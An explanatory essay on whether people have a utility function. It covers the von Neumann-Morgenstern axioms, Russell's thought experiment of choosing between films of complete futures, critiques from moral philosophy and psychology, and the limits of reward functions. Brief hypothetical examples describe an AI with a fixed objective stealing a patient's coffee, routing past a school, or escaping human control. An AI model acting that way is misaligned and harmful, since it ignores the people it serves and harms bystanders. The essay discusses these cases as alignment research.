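# Whether there is a single human utility function, and why preferences can be modelled as comparisons between complete futures

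## Preferences, utility functions and the goals given to machines

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its basic concept is preference, usually represented by a utility function that assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers use them to work out what a rational person would choose, and AI researchers use them, or close relatives such as reward functions, to specify a machine's goals. People who want machines to serve human preferences sometimes speak of "the human utility function", as though humanity, or at least each person, had one that only needed to be found. Whether that is so depends on what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them.

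### Putting options in order

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. Options can be events as well as things to buy. In the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, an imaginary Marty prefers that Hillary Clinton win the 2008 election and that Apple stock double in value. A person can also be indifferent between two options, which means judging them equally desirable rather than having no view about them.

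A preference ordering is a ranking of options that says, for pairs of them, which one the person prefers or that the person is indifferent. Two conditions make such a ranking orderly enough for numbers:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (The same goes for indifference.)

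Completeness fails when a person finds two options incomparable, meaning that they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and someone might well have no answer. Economists who define preference as a disposition to choose avoid the problem, because a person who must pick will pick something. This solution doesn't work for those who define preference as a judgement.

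Maurice, a traveller in an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has preferences that violate transitivity. He would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because Rome would need a higher number than the mountains, the mountains a higher number than home, and home a higher number than Rome.

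If someone's ordering of a finite set of options is complete and transitive, we can represent it with numbers by ranking the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and numbering the places. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, tea gets 3, coffee gets 2 and milk gets 1. The numbers 100, 0 and −8 would work just as well, because they give the same order. Only the order matters, so the gap of 100 between tea and coffee has no meaning.

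When the numbers assigned to outcomes show only their order, comparing gambles by their averages is unreliable, because the result can depend on which numbers were chosen. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

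### Measuring with lotteries

The philosopher Frank Ramsey offered a solution in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They asked people, in effect, to compare lotteries as well as plain outcomes. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Suppose the tea drinker can have either a cup of coffee or a glass that will hold tea or milk depending on the toss of a fair coin. If she takes the coffee, then coffee plausibly lies closer to tea than to milk in her estimation. She doesn't have to say how strongly she feels about anything, only which of the two options she prefers.

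With all probabilities available, and not just even odds, the same trick yields exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works it through with three holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam, the worst, a utility of 0 and Cardiff, the best, a utility of 1. Now consider a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Then the utility of Bangkok is

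3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Had you been indifferent already at a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would have had a utility of 0.1, hardly an improvement on Amsterdam.

The calculation assumes, so far without justification, that you value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces this assumption with conditions on your preferences.

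### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The usual modern form of the theorem has four axioms about preferences between lotteries. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

1. Completeness, as above, for any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity, as above, for any three.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ordering, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
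4. Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, then mixing each with the same chance of some third thing C leaves that preference in place.

If A is death, B is the status quo and C is ten dollars, continuity implies that a gamble between death and ten dollars is acceptable when the chance of death is small enough. This sounds wrong to many people, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at a tiny risk from the traffic. Independence requires that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect how they compare. A further technical assumption is that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

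Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities in a lottery L, and O₁, O₂ and so on for its outcomes. The expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

The holiday example shows why this works. You are indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so independence lets you swap one for the other inside a lottery. A lottery with even odds of Bangkok and Amsterdam then becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. You can reduce every lottery over the three cities in this way to some chance of Cardiff, the best outcome, with Amsterdam, the worst, as the alternative. You then choose the lottery with the larger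 chance of Cardiff. For example, you prefer a 2/5 chance of Cardiff to the Bangkok–Amsterdam lottery, because 0.4 is greater than 0.375. The chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility on the scale from 0 to 1.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, however. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because every expected utility changes in the same way and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. No other change is allowed, because once the two ends have their numbers, the person's indifferences determine the rest. Mathematicians say that the function is unique up to its scale and zero point.

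Temperature behaves the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68, so "twice as hot" on one scale isn't twice as hot on the other, though ratios between differences are the same on both. For the same reason, it makes no sense to say that Cardiff is worth so many times as much as Bangkok, but one can say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. That comparison describes which risks the person would accept, not how much pleasure either city would bring. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectations one may legitimately calculate.

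### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a conditional. It describes preferences that meet the axioms, and it gives no evidence that anybody's preferences do meet them. A well-known case, due to the French economist Allais, suggests that many people's don't. Imagine a draw from a hundred tickets, and two separate choices:

| | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | $2400 for certain | 33 tickets pay $2500, 66 pay $2400, one pays nothing |
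| Another choice | 34 tickets pay $2400, the rest nothing | 33 tickets pay $2500, the rest nothing |

Many people take the certain $2400 in the one case and the chance at $2500 in the other. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first choice requires that 0.34 × u($2400) be greater than 0.33 × u($2500), and the second requires the reverse. So no utility function represents both choices. People often defend the pair by saying that it would be awful to end up with nothing when they could have had $2400 for sure, and it is hard to call that silly. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the mistake lies in people's choices or in the axiom.

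Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that whether people can always say which of two alternatives they prefer is "a question of fact", and conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who cannot. They added that a mathematical theory is still possible without this assumption, known as completeness, but that each option's utility would then be a list of several numbers. They thought this less satisfactory and left it aside. Outside economics, incomplete preferences may be normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of preference logic, people in many everyday cases neither have complete preferences nor need them. The axioms are primarily a standard for rational preference. Using them to describe actual people requires the further hypothesis that people are largely rational, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* makes explicit.

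### The objective in the machine

AI researchers adopted utility theory early. Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) traces the theory's idea of rationality from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as settled, through Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century notion of utility to von Neumann and Morgenstern. In the 1940s and 1950s, some researchers seeking a definition of machine intelligence tried to imitate human thinking, but the definition that prevailed was based on this idea of rationality. It counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. The designer supplies the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route finder gets a destination and a cost function, and looks for the path that minimises that function. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function, and learns to act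 so as to maximise the expected total of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Russell calls this the standard model of AI.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and used numbers to summarise them. In the standard model, a designer writes the utility function first, and the machine's "preferences" are whatever follows from maximising it. An ideal machine of this kind therefore has a utility function, but it may not be the right one.

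A fixed objective is a goal given to a machine in advance, which the machine treats as complete and correct. This does no harm in Go, where winning is all that matters. Elsewhere, the harm comes mostly from what the objective omits. A navigation program whose only objective is to minimise travel time will choose a route past a school at closing time over an empty road that takes one second longer. Anything missing from the objective has a weight of zero, so a maximiser will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in what the objective includes. Better planning does not help, because a better planner finds more such trades. Russell expects that people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly in the real world, and he argues that highly capable machines with wrongly stated objectives could escape human control. That argument concerns future systems,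 and how bad the outcome would be depends on how much a given error leaves out. Even the weaker conclusion that objectives are likely to be misstated raises the question of preferences, because judging whether an objective is wrong requires some account of what it should have matched.

Russell thinks the goal given to a machine should match people's own objectives. He equates those objectives with people's preferences among lotteries over complete futures, which are full specifications of how things go from now on.

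Designers of present-day systems often have the machine learn a reward function from people instead of writing one themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a program fits a reward function to their comparisons, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such methods still rely on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Fitting a function to people's comparisons does not show that those people had a utility function.

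### Three claims in one phrase

"The human utility function" can mean that all people share one utility function, that each person has one, or that a person keeps the same one over time. Accepting one of these claims can leave another open. If every adult in a town had unchanging preferences that satisfied the four axioms, but no two ranked holidays alike, each would have a lasting utility function that no one else shared. A woman whose preferences satisfied the axioms at both twenty and fifty, but whose rankings had changed in between, would have a different utility function at each age.

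The theorem does not support the idea of a shared utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they were dealing with the utilities of one person and that nothing followed about comparisons between people. Even two people with identical preferences over every lottery may differ in ways their utility functions don't capture. Both may rank Cardiff first, for example, though one is delighted by it and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding their utilities would therefore require an extra rule for matching the scales. A designer can choose such a rule and calculate a total for a whole population, but the total would be a product of that rule, not a utility function that the population shared.

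The axioms bear directly on the claim that each person has a utility function, and that claim is false for anyone who chooses like Maurice. A program that fits reward functions to choices will still produce one for Maurice, because it can only output reward functions, and the result will include at least one ranking that he rejects.

The axioms relate preferences that a person holds at the same time, so someone who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Friday violates none of them. Adding dates to the options lets a single ordering cover both preferences, and this works well enough for passing tastes. It works less well when a woman at twenty and the same woman at fifty disagree about how her years after fifty should go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the assumption that preferences are static among the weaknesses of aligning a machine with one person's rewards. Russell also regards changing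 preferences as a serious open problem, and asks whether the machine should try to help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average over time.

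## Choosing between two films of one's future

Nobody has ever had to choose between two complete futures, with every detail settled, so it isn't obvious what it would mean to prefer one. Russell (2019) answers with a thought experiment in *Human Compatible*. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead from now on "in sufficient detail and breadth" to give you a virtual experience of it. Russell claims that you could then say which you prefer, or that you are indifferent.

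The passage is in his second chapter, and he repeats it nearly word for word in the seventh, where he sets out principles for machines that serve people. He adds there that preferences in this sense cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future.

Russell is partly defining what it means to prefer one future to another, which is to be disposed to pick it after watching both films. He also claims that an ordinary adult would have an answer, and that her answers would be "roughly consistent" with one another. He says this just after conceding that people in experiments systematically break the axioms of utility theory. He attributes this to the difficulty of deciding rather than to the preferences themselves. People can't find the best moves in chess either, although it is a tiny world with clear rules, and this doesn't show that they are indifferent to losing.

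One can accept the definition and reject Russell's claim about people. A woman who leaves the cinema finding the two lives incomparable is a counterexample to the claim, but her case is consistent with the definition, which implies that she has no preference between those two lives.

### Why nobody needs to make the films

Russell uses films because people usually make choices with too little information. In his example, a careers adviser asks Alice, who is about to leave school, to choose between "librarian" and "coal miner". She doesn't know how she would take to coal dust or book dust, can't work out how to make the best of either career, and has no idea whether the local mine will stay open. Her answer is some evidence of what she cares about, but it also reflects her guesses about the mine. In a note, Russell describes her as really comparing two probability distributions over complete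 futures, each assuming that she acts as well as possible from then on. The films remove the guessing and the calculation, so her choice depends only on what she cares about.

Russell admits in the same note that nobody can carry out the experiment, because people never get to examine their futures in detail before choosing. There are also far too many possible lives to compare. He estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion motor-control choices in a lifetime. For comparison, he imagines a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest real one. In a year, it could list every possible sequence of English words only up to eleven words long.

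*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a self-described newcomer's online summary of the book, objects that a person couldn't conceive of all the lives open to her. That is true, and it would make any plan to show people the films unworkable, but a definition can rest on a test that nobody performs. A sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve if someone dropped it in water. In the same way, Alice can prefer one of two futures now because of what she would say if she saw them. In Sean Carroll's podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell says only that "in principle" he could state a preference between any two possible futures.

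Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as highly uncertain, in a passage quoted by the magazine editor Nathan Gardels in *Human-Compatible AI*. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls a request for coffee a "little local manifestation" of a person's overall preferences, so such a request gives a machine one small clue about them.

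The comparison with sugar depends on two conditions, though. We know what it is to drop sugar in water, and the water doesn't turn the sugar into something else before it dissolves. Before Russell, philosophers who tried something very like the two films had trouble with each condition.

### Informed selves in moral philosophy

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered the idea that a person's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. Richard Brandt based a kind of therapy on a similar idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. For example, a student who wants to be a surgeon because of a television series might lose the wish after repeatedly picturing the actual hours.

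Peter Railton illustrates his version in *Moral Realism* (1986) with Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances and reasons without error. This informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton thinks this is what makes clear fluids good for him.

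Philosophers call these full-information theories. They are theories of what is good for a person, whereas Russell wants to define only what she prefers, without telling people what they ought to value. The difference is smaller than it looks, because preferences in Russell's sense are already free of ignorance. If Lonnie watched two films of his future, one with milk and one with water, he would pick the water, so on Russell's definition he prefers that future even while he is asking for milk. His preferences may not be free of anything else, though, and a cruel man's preferences can still be cruel after he has seen the films.

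Railton's informed Lonnie chooses for a Lonnie who will go on knowing as little as before. Someone choosing between the films must likewise choose for a self who will remember nothing of them, because some of what is good in a life depends on not having seen it already. A woman who loves a close game of chess would get little out of one whose every move she had watched in advance, and as a viewer she might well be bored by the life with the most chess in it. Russell doesn't mention the condition that the viewer forgets the films, but it is easy to add.

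### One viewer, two lives

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised the harder problem that perhaps nobody could occupy the informed position.

Suppose one film shows Teresa entering a closed convent at eighteen, and the other shows her reporting on wars. Sobel argues that what some lives are like depends on what the person living them doesn't know. The convent is peaceful partly because she has never seen a shelled town. If Teresa watches the war film while remembering the convent, she experiences the life of a reporter who has a convent in her past, which is a different life. Written descriptions would avoid this problem, but Teresa can't tell from a description what a life would be like, which is why the films let her experience each one virtually.

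The order of the films matters for the same reason. The convent may look like a rescue if Teresa has just watched the war, but like a waste of forty years if she watches the convent first. Sobel considers wiping the viewer's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but he doubts that a person who received them all at once could judge well. Rosati questions whose judgment this would be. Teresa's shyness and faith limit what she can appreciate. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have lost those limits, and it is unclear why that person's tastes should settle anything for Teresa.

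On Russell's definition, Teresa's preference is just what she would say after watching the films. If she would say "convent" after one order and "war" after the other, the definition assigns her two conflicting preferences. The objection therefore applies to the definition itself, whereas it would only raise a problem of measurement if she already had a preference that the films failed to bring out. The simplest repair is to say that she prefers a life only if she would pick it in either order. Teresa then has no preference between the convent and the war, and Russell has to give up his claim that a viewer always has an answer, at least for pairs like hers.

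Many pairs aren't like Teresa's. Russell remarks that a clear preference would often emerge long before anyone had filled in all the details of the films. This seems right for two lives that differ mainly in that one contains thirty years of untreated back pain, which would be unattractive whichever film she watched first. Nobody knows how common such pairs are compared with pairs like Teresa's.

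Answering Rosati's worry about the changed viewer requires a further distinction, which Russell draws later in the book but doesn't apply to the films. He separates preference update, in which a person learns what her preferences are, from preference change, which at the extreme he likens to the effect of a drug or brain surgery. The viewer's verdict should count if a film only updates her preferences, but not if it changes them. However, some things are hard to learn about without changing. For example, it may be impossible to find out what prayer is like for a believer without starting to believe.

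Stuart Armstrong, who researches how machines might learn human preferences, raised a related worry when speaking to the Future of Life Institute. He warned that pushing a person's preferences to be consistent with one another would probably lose valuable ones, because very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent. Armstrong was talking about making preferences more consistent rather than better informed, but a film-maker who tried to produce an ideal viewer could lose valuable preferences just as easily.

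### Two lives that feel the same

Robert Nozick's experience machine, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), would give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people had good reason not to plug in, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were.

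In one film of Anna's future she writes a novel, and in the other she floats in the tank and has exactly the experiences of Anna the novelist. If a film shows only what a life is like from the inside, the two films are identical, so Anna can't prefer either. Yet she may care a great deal which future she gets. On this reading the definition of preference is wrong, because Anna can have a preference that watching the films would not reveal. The definition has to allow for someone who would refuse the tank, even though some people who refuse it are surely only clinging to the life they are used to, and others would gladly climb in.

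A film with enough breadth would solve this problem by cutting from the novel to the body floating in the tank. Russell must want it to do so, since he says that preferences cover everything you might care about. One of his notes supports this. You might want some outcome but prefer going without it to getting it with a machine's help. In that case the machine shouldn't help, unless perhaps it can do so without your ever noticing, and Russell adds that you may have preferences about undetectable help too. A life with such help could feel exactly like a life without it. So "virtual experience" is a poor name for what the viewer gets, because some of what she needs to see makes no difference to how the life feels.

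The films must also include events that the person choosing never experiences. A father wants his daughter to do well after he dies, and a woman would hate a marriage in which her husband deceived her for forty years, even if she never found out. Russell writes that people's preferences extend over the lives of their children and grandchildren, so the father's film has to continue after his death. From then on, it no longer simulates his experiences, and he watches his daughter as an ordinary spectator. There are also formal reasons for defining the options this broadly.

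Films this broad can give meaning to preferences that real life never tests. Russell holds that if a preference couldn't affect any choice, actual or hypothetical, it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists. The father may never face a real choice that affects his daughter's old age, but he would choose between the films, and that gives his preference a meaning. The wife's answer is harder to interpret. Watching the affair will hurt her, whereas living through it in ignorance wouldn't, so she may reject that film just because it was horrible to watch. Anyone using her answer would have to separate her distress at watching the film from her view of the marriage, which is only a problem of measurement.

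### Durian, vampires and children

Some people think durian tastes better than any other fruit, and others compare it to sewage. Russell writes that he avoided trying it before his book came out, to remain neutral. He doesn't know whether he will love it or hate it, but he thinks the question has an answer, and that he could learn more by eating some or by comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters. He can also be unsure which of two Go positions he prefers, but that is because there are too many possible moves to work through.

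People can also be wrong about their tastes. Harriet, who stands for the human in many of Russell's examples, might be convinced that she would dislike durian and always avoid it, until someone slips a little into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. A robot that detected a genetic disposition to like durian could predict her taste before she discovered it. The definition of preference still holds in such cases, but what Harriet says or buys is weak evidence of what she prefers.

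Russell says that you may not know in advance which film you will prefer, even after reading a plot summary, but that there is an answer, "based on who you are now", just as there is with the durian. This is plausible for fruit, because you already have the senses of taste and smell that will determine whether you like it, but it is less plausible for experiences that change who you are.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) also discusses durian, but as a minor case. Tasting it teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way, and leaves you otherwise much as you were. Having a first child can teach you something just as new and also change what you care about most. Paul's more fanciful example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you that it is marvellous and that you can't understand until you try, but they now have the tastes of vampires.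 Paul argues that you can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for you and picking the better one.

The films supply what you can't imagine. You would learn nothing that matters from a film that showed only a vampire's capes and castles, but a film that made you feel the thirst and enjoy it would leave you wanting blood. Russell's comparison depends on who you are now, which rules out a viewer whose preferences the film has changed. It therefore requires someone who knows from the inside what it is like to love the taste of blood but doesn't love it.

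Perhaps there could be such a person. Ex-smokers, for example, know what it is like to want a cigarette. Children are a harder case, because it is unclear whether anyone could know what loving this particular child is like without loving her. If no such viewer is possible, you are in Teresa's position and the definition gives you no preference about having the child. If the viewer is possible but hard to produce, the difficulty is only practical. Showing you films today doesn't settle whether your verdict after years of parenthood should count as well, which is a question about how preferences change over a life.

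Paul suggests that you can choose an experience to find out who you will become. A viewer can respect that reason, like the chess player's, by choosing on behalf of someone who hasn't seen the film.

### A film for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worries about futures that people couldn't understand at all. He expects a superintelligent machine to have options that no human could have imagined. He can't give an example because he is human himself, so he uses an analogy in which people take the machine's place and their purpose is to serve ants. These people do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts.

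Conitzer tells the story in a series of invented memoirs. In the first, people build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, which isn't part of these tasks, so when a disease arrives, they don't know what to do and the colonies collapse. In the second, people can act as they choose and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the nests.

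In the memoir closest to the two films, people ask what the ants would want if they could comprehend what people comprehend. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer connects this memoir with approaches, such as Russell's, in which a machine is uncertain about human preferences and has to learn them from behaviour, but he isn't sure that the council's question means anything.

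Suppose the council shows an ant two films, one with the spaceship and one without. An ordinary ant would see light and movement at most. An ant that could follow the plot would understand planets and the passage of time, but it is hard to see why its choice should count as the ordinary ant's preference. Rosati's objection applies here too, but the gap between the viewer and the creature she is choosing for is far wider, and more footage won't close it. If some futures are as far beyond people's understanding as the spaceship is beyond the ant's, then the definition gives no answer about those futures, and a machine that announced people's preferences between them would be making those preferences up.

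It is hard to say how much of the future would be beyond people's understanding, since people can learn new concepts in a way that ants can't. A medieval farmer who saw a film of a heart transplant would be horrified, but after some lessons he could form a sensible view on whether he wanted one. Conitzer suggests that many people who work on alignment may have in mind a machine whose advantage over us is smaller than ours over ants. Even a viewer who understood almost nothing else in a film of her future could still notice that everyone she loved had died.

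Conitzer notes in a footnote that concepts people already have can also cause problems. Someone may care about what happens to ghosts, which is a difficulty for a machine whose accurate model of the world contains none. No film of a possible future can show her grandparents as contented ghosts. This is a less serious problem for the definition than the spaceship, because finding out that there are no ghosts is ordinary learning. The viewer can then decide what, if anything, she still wants for her grandparents' sake.

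### The cold-water experiment

The viewer gives her verdict after watching, so she has to rely on memory, which psychologists have reason to distrust. The best-known evidence is in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier. Each of their 32 volunteers held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which is still unpleasant but less so. The trials were seven minutes apart, and their order varied between volunteers. Asked afterwards which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

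If what counts is total discomfort, this makes no sense, because the long trial contains everything in the short one and then another half a minute of cold. Kahneman's explanation is that people looking back pay little attention to how long something lasted and judge it mainly by its worst moment and its last. Suppose the discomfort is 8 at the lower temperature and 6 at the higher, and ignore the gradual warming. The totals are

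short trial: 60 × 8 = 480

long trial: 60 × 8 + 30 × 6 = 660.

But if people remember a trial's pain as the average of its worst and last moments, the short trial scores (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and the long one (8 + 6)/2 = 7. The long trial leaves a milder memory even though it contains more pain. Kahneman distinguishes the experiencing self, who goes through the long trial's total pain of 660, from the remembering self, who decides what to do next.

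Choosing between two films seems to leave the decision to the remembering self. A viewer who has watched both might prefer the longer and more painful life because it ends well, and it isn't clear whether that would be a preference or a mistake. Russell reports that Kahneman gives both answers, writing that the remembering self "simply made a mistake" but also that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want.

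Russell is less inclined to see an error, because nothing obliges people to value an experience by adding up its moments. Harriet may prefer one moment worth 40 and four worth nothing to five moments worth 10 each, even though the first option totals 40 and the second 50. The memory of an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam can also help someone through years of drudgery, and a sum of the pleasures felt that afternoon would leave this out.

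Those are fair points, but they do little to justify the volunteers' choice. Hardly anyone needs a slightly fonder memory of cold water, and the most likely explanation is that the volunteers didn't quite realise what they were choosing. One could test this by telling them that the long trial is the short one plus thirty seconds of milder pain. If any of them then switched, their first choice was a mistake by their own standards. The definition could accommodate such mistakes, because Russell asks for films in sufficient detail, which includes how long things last. The viewer should be able to check the running time, go back, and perhaps play the two films side by side. The experiment is a problem for anyone who asks people afterwards how something was and treats the answer as their preference.

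Even so, the viewer can consider the shape of a life as well as the sum of its moments. Two careers can contain the same good and bad years in opposite orders, and many people would prefer the one that improves to the one that declines. Someone can have that preference while knowing all the facts. And if one of the volunteers knew what the longer trial added and still wanted the gentler ending, he would simply prefer the ninety-second trial to the sixty-second one.

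## Why the things compared are complete futures

Harriet asks her robot to fetch some coffee. If a café across the street sells it for three dollars, she wants the robot to go. If the nearest cup is a two-hour drive away, or belongs to a patient asleep in a hospital bed, she would rather go without. Like anyone asking for coffee, she doesn't mention these conditions.

In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell gives "fetch some coffee" a modest meaning. It suggests that coffee is worth more to the person than the robot would otherwise have expected, other things being equal. That leaves a lot open. Here are four ways Harriet's morning could go, from best to worst in her opinion:

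1. The robot brings coffee from across the street.
2. She has no coffee, and the morning is otherwise ordinary.
3. The robot brings coffee after a four-hour round trip.
4. The robot takes the patient's coffee.

From her request, the robot can infer that she ranks the first morning above the second, which is almost the same but without the coffee, but not where she ranks the other two. Coffee itself can't be ranked, because she gets it in the best morning and in the two worst. A robot with coffee as its fixed objective would steal from the patient rather than come back without coffee.

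Adding details to the request helps, but the effect of each detail depends on the others. Someone might be willing to pay twenty dollars for a cup at the end of a terrible week, unless it is her last twenty before payday. The description is long enough only when nothing left out could change her answer, and by then it describes a complete future. It can omit the past, because the past is the same whatever she chooses.

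Utility theory also needs these full descriptions, because it gives an outcome the same number in every lottery where that outcome appears. If "coffee" covers the first, third and fourth mornings, no single number fits all three.

But Harriet, like the school-leaver choosing a career, can't pick a complete future. The café may be shut, or the robot may knock down a cyclist. Her options are lotteries, which is why Russell writes of "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". Lotteries also measure how strongly she prefers one future to another. Suppose the morning with coffee has a utility of 1, the ordinary morning without it 0.99999, and the morning with an injured cyclist 0. If p is the chance of the accident and nothing else can go wrong, sending the robot has an expected utility of 1 − p. She should send it only if p is below one in 100,000.

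### Goods, actions and end states

Economists usually rank bundles of goods rather than single goods, because a left shoe is worth little without the right one. But a bundle doesn't specify when Harriet gets the coffee or who goes without.

Single actions aren't the right things to compare either, because their value can depend on what follows. Turning a car key is worth doing on some mornings and disastrous on others. Some people do care about actions for their own sake, and Harriet might object to the robot lying its way to the front of the queue even if the lie harmed nobody. A complete future includes everyone's actions, so her preferences between futures can take the lie into account. Having such preferences therefore doesn't commit her to the view that only results matter.

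Another possibility is to rank only final states. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a short mathematical essay, does this by design, attaching value to the state of the world at some final time and none to the steps on the way. That suits chess, where only the result counts, but people can also care about what happens along the way. Suppose a surgeon could operate on Harriet with or without an anaesthetic, and in either case would give her a drug that erased all memory of the operation. She could be in exactly the same condition the next day either way and still very much want the anaesthetic.

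### Two dinners

Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each moment and adds up the rewards. This is less crude than valuing only the final state, since an hour of pain can lower the total even if nobody remembers it. Still, some ordinary preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards.

A diner will eat out tonight and tomorrow, and each dinner will be pizza or curry. He likes variety, so he prefers pizza-then-curry to either repeated menu, and he prefers curry-then-pizza to either repeated menu as well. Try to give each dinner a reward, so that the better menu always has the higher total. The rewards may differ between the two evenings, in case he cares less about tomorrow. Write r₁ for tonight's rewards and r₂ for tomorrow's. His preferences require, among other things, that

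r₁(pizza) + r₂(curry) > r₁(pizza) + r₂(pizza)

r₁(curry) + r₂(pizza) > r₁(curry) + r₂(curry).

If we add the two lines together, the left side is the total for the two varied menus and the right side is the total for the two repeated ones. Both sides contain the same four numbers, so the left can't be greater, and no way of assigning a reward to each dinner fits his preferences.

His preferences are not irrational. A utility function over whole menus represents them, with 1 for each varied menu and 0 for each repeated one. They also satisfy the independence axiom, which applies to alternatives of which only one will happen. He is going to eat both dinners, so the axiom does not forbid one from affecting the value of the other.

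If a coin toss decides between the two varied menus, he has an even chance of pizza tonight and an even chance of pizza tomorrow. The same is true if a coin toss decides between the two repeated menus. Adding up rewards evening by evening therefore gives the two lotteries the same value, but he prefers the first. He cares about how the two evenings go together, and a separate forecast for each evening leaves that out.

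The usual fix is to include the history in the state, which is the description of the situation that the reward depends on. If tomorrow's state includes tonight's dinner, the reward can be 1 for a change of dish and 0 for a repeat, and the totals rank the futures correctly.

This adds few states when only the last dinner matters. But if every earlier dinner might matter, there are over 500 million possible histories by the thirtieth evening, and each needs its own state. A machine that learns by trial and error would never be in the same state twice, so it could learn from past dinners only by working out which histories are alike. And once the state contains the whole history, one can set every reward to zero except the last and let that one be the value of the complete sequence. The last reward is then a utility function over complete futures.

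### What reward functions cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked what Markov rewards can express in general. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning machine, Bob, using only such rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies (rules that fix an action for each state), a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. Trajectories are sequences of states and actions, so they resemble small complete futures.

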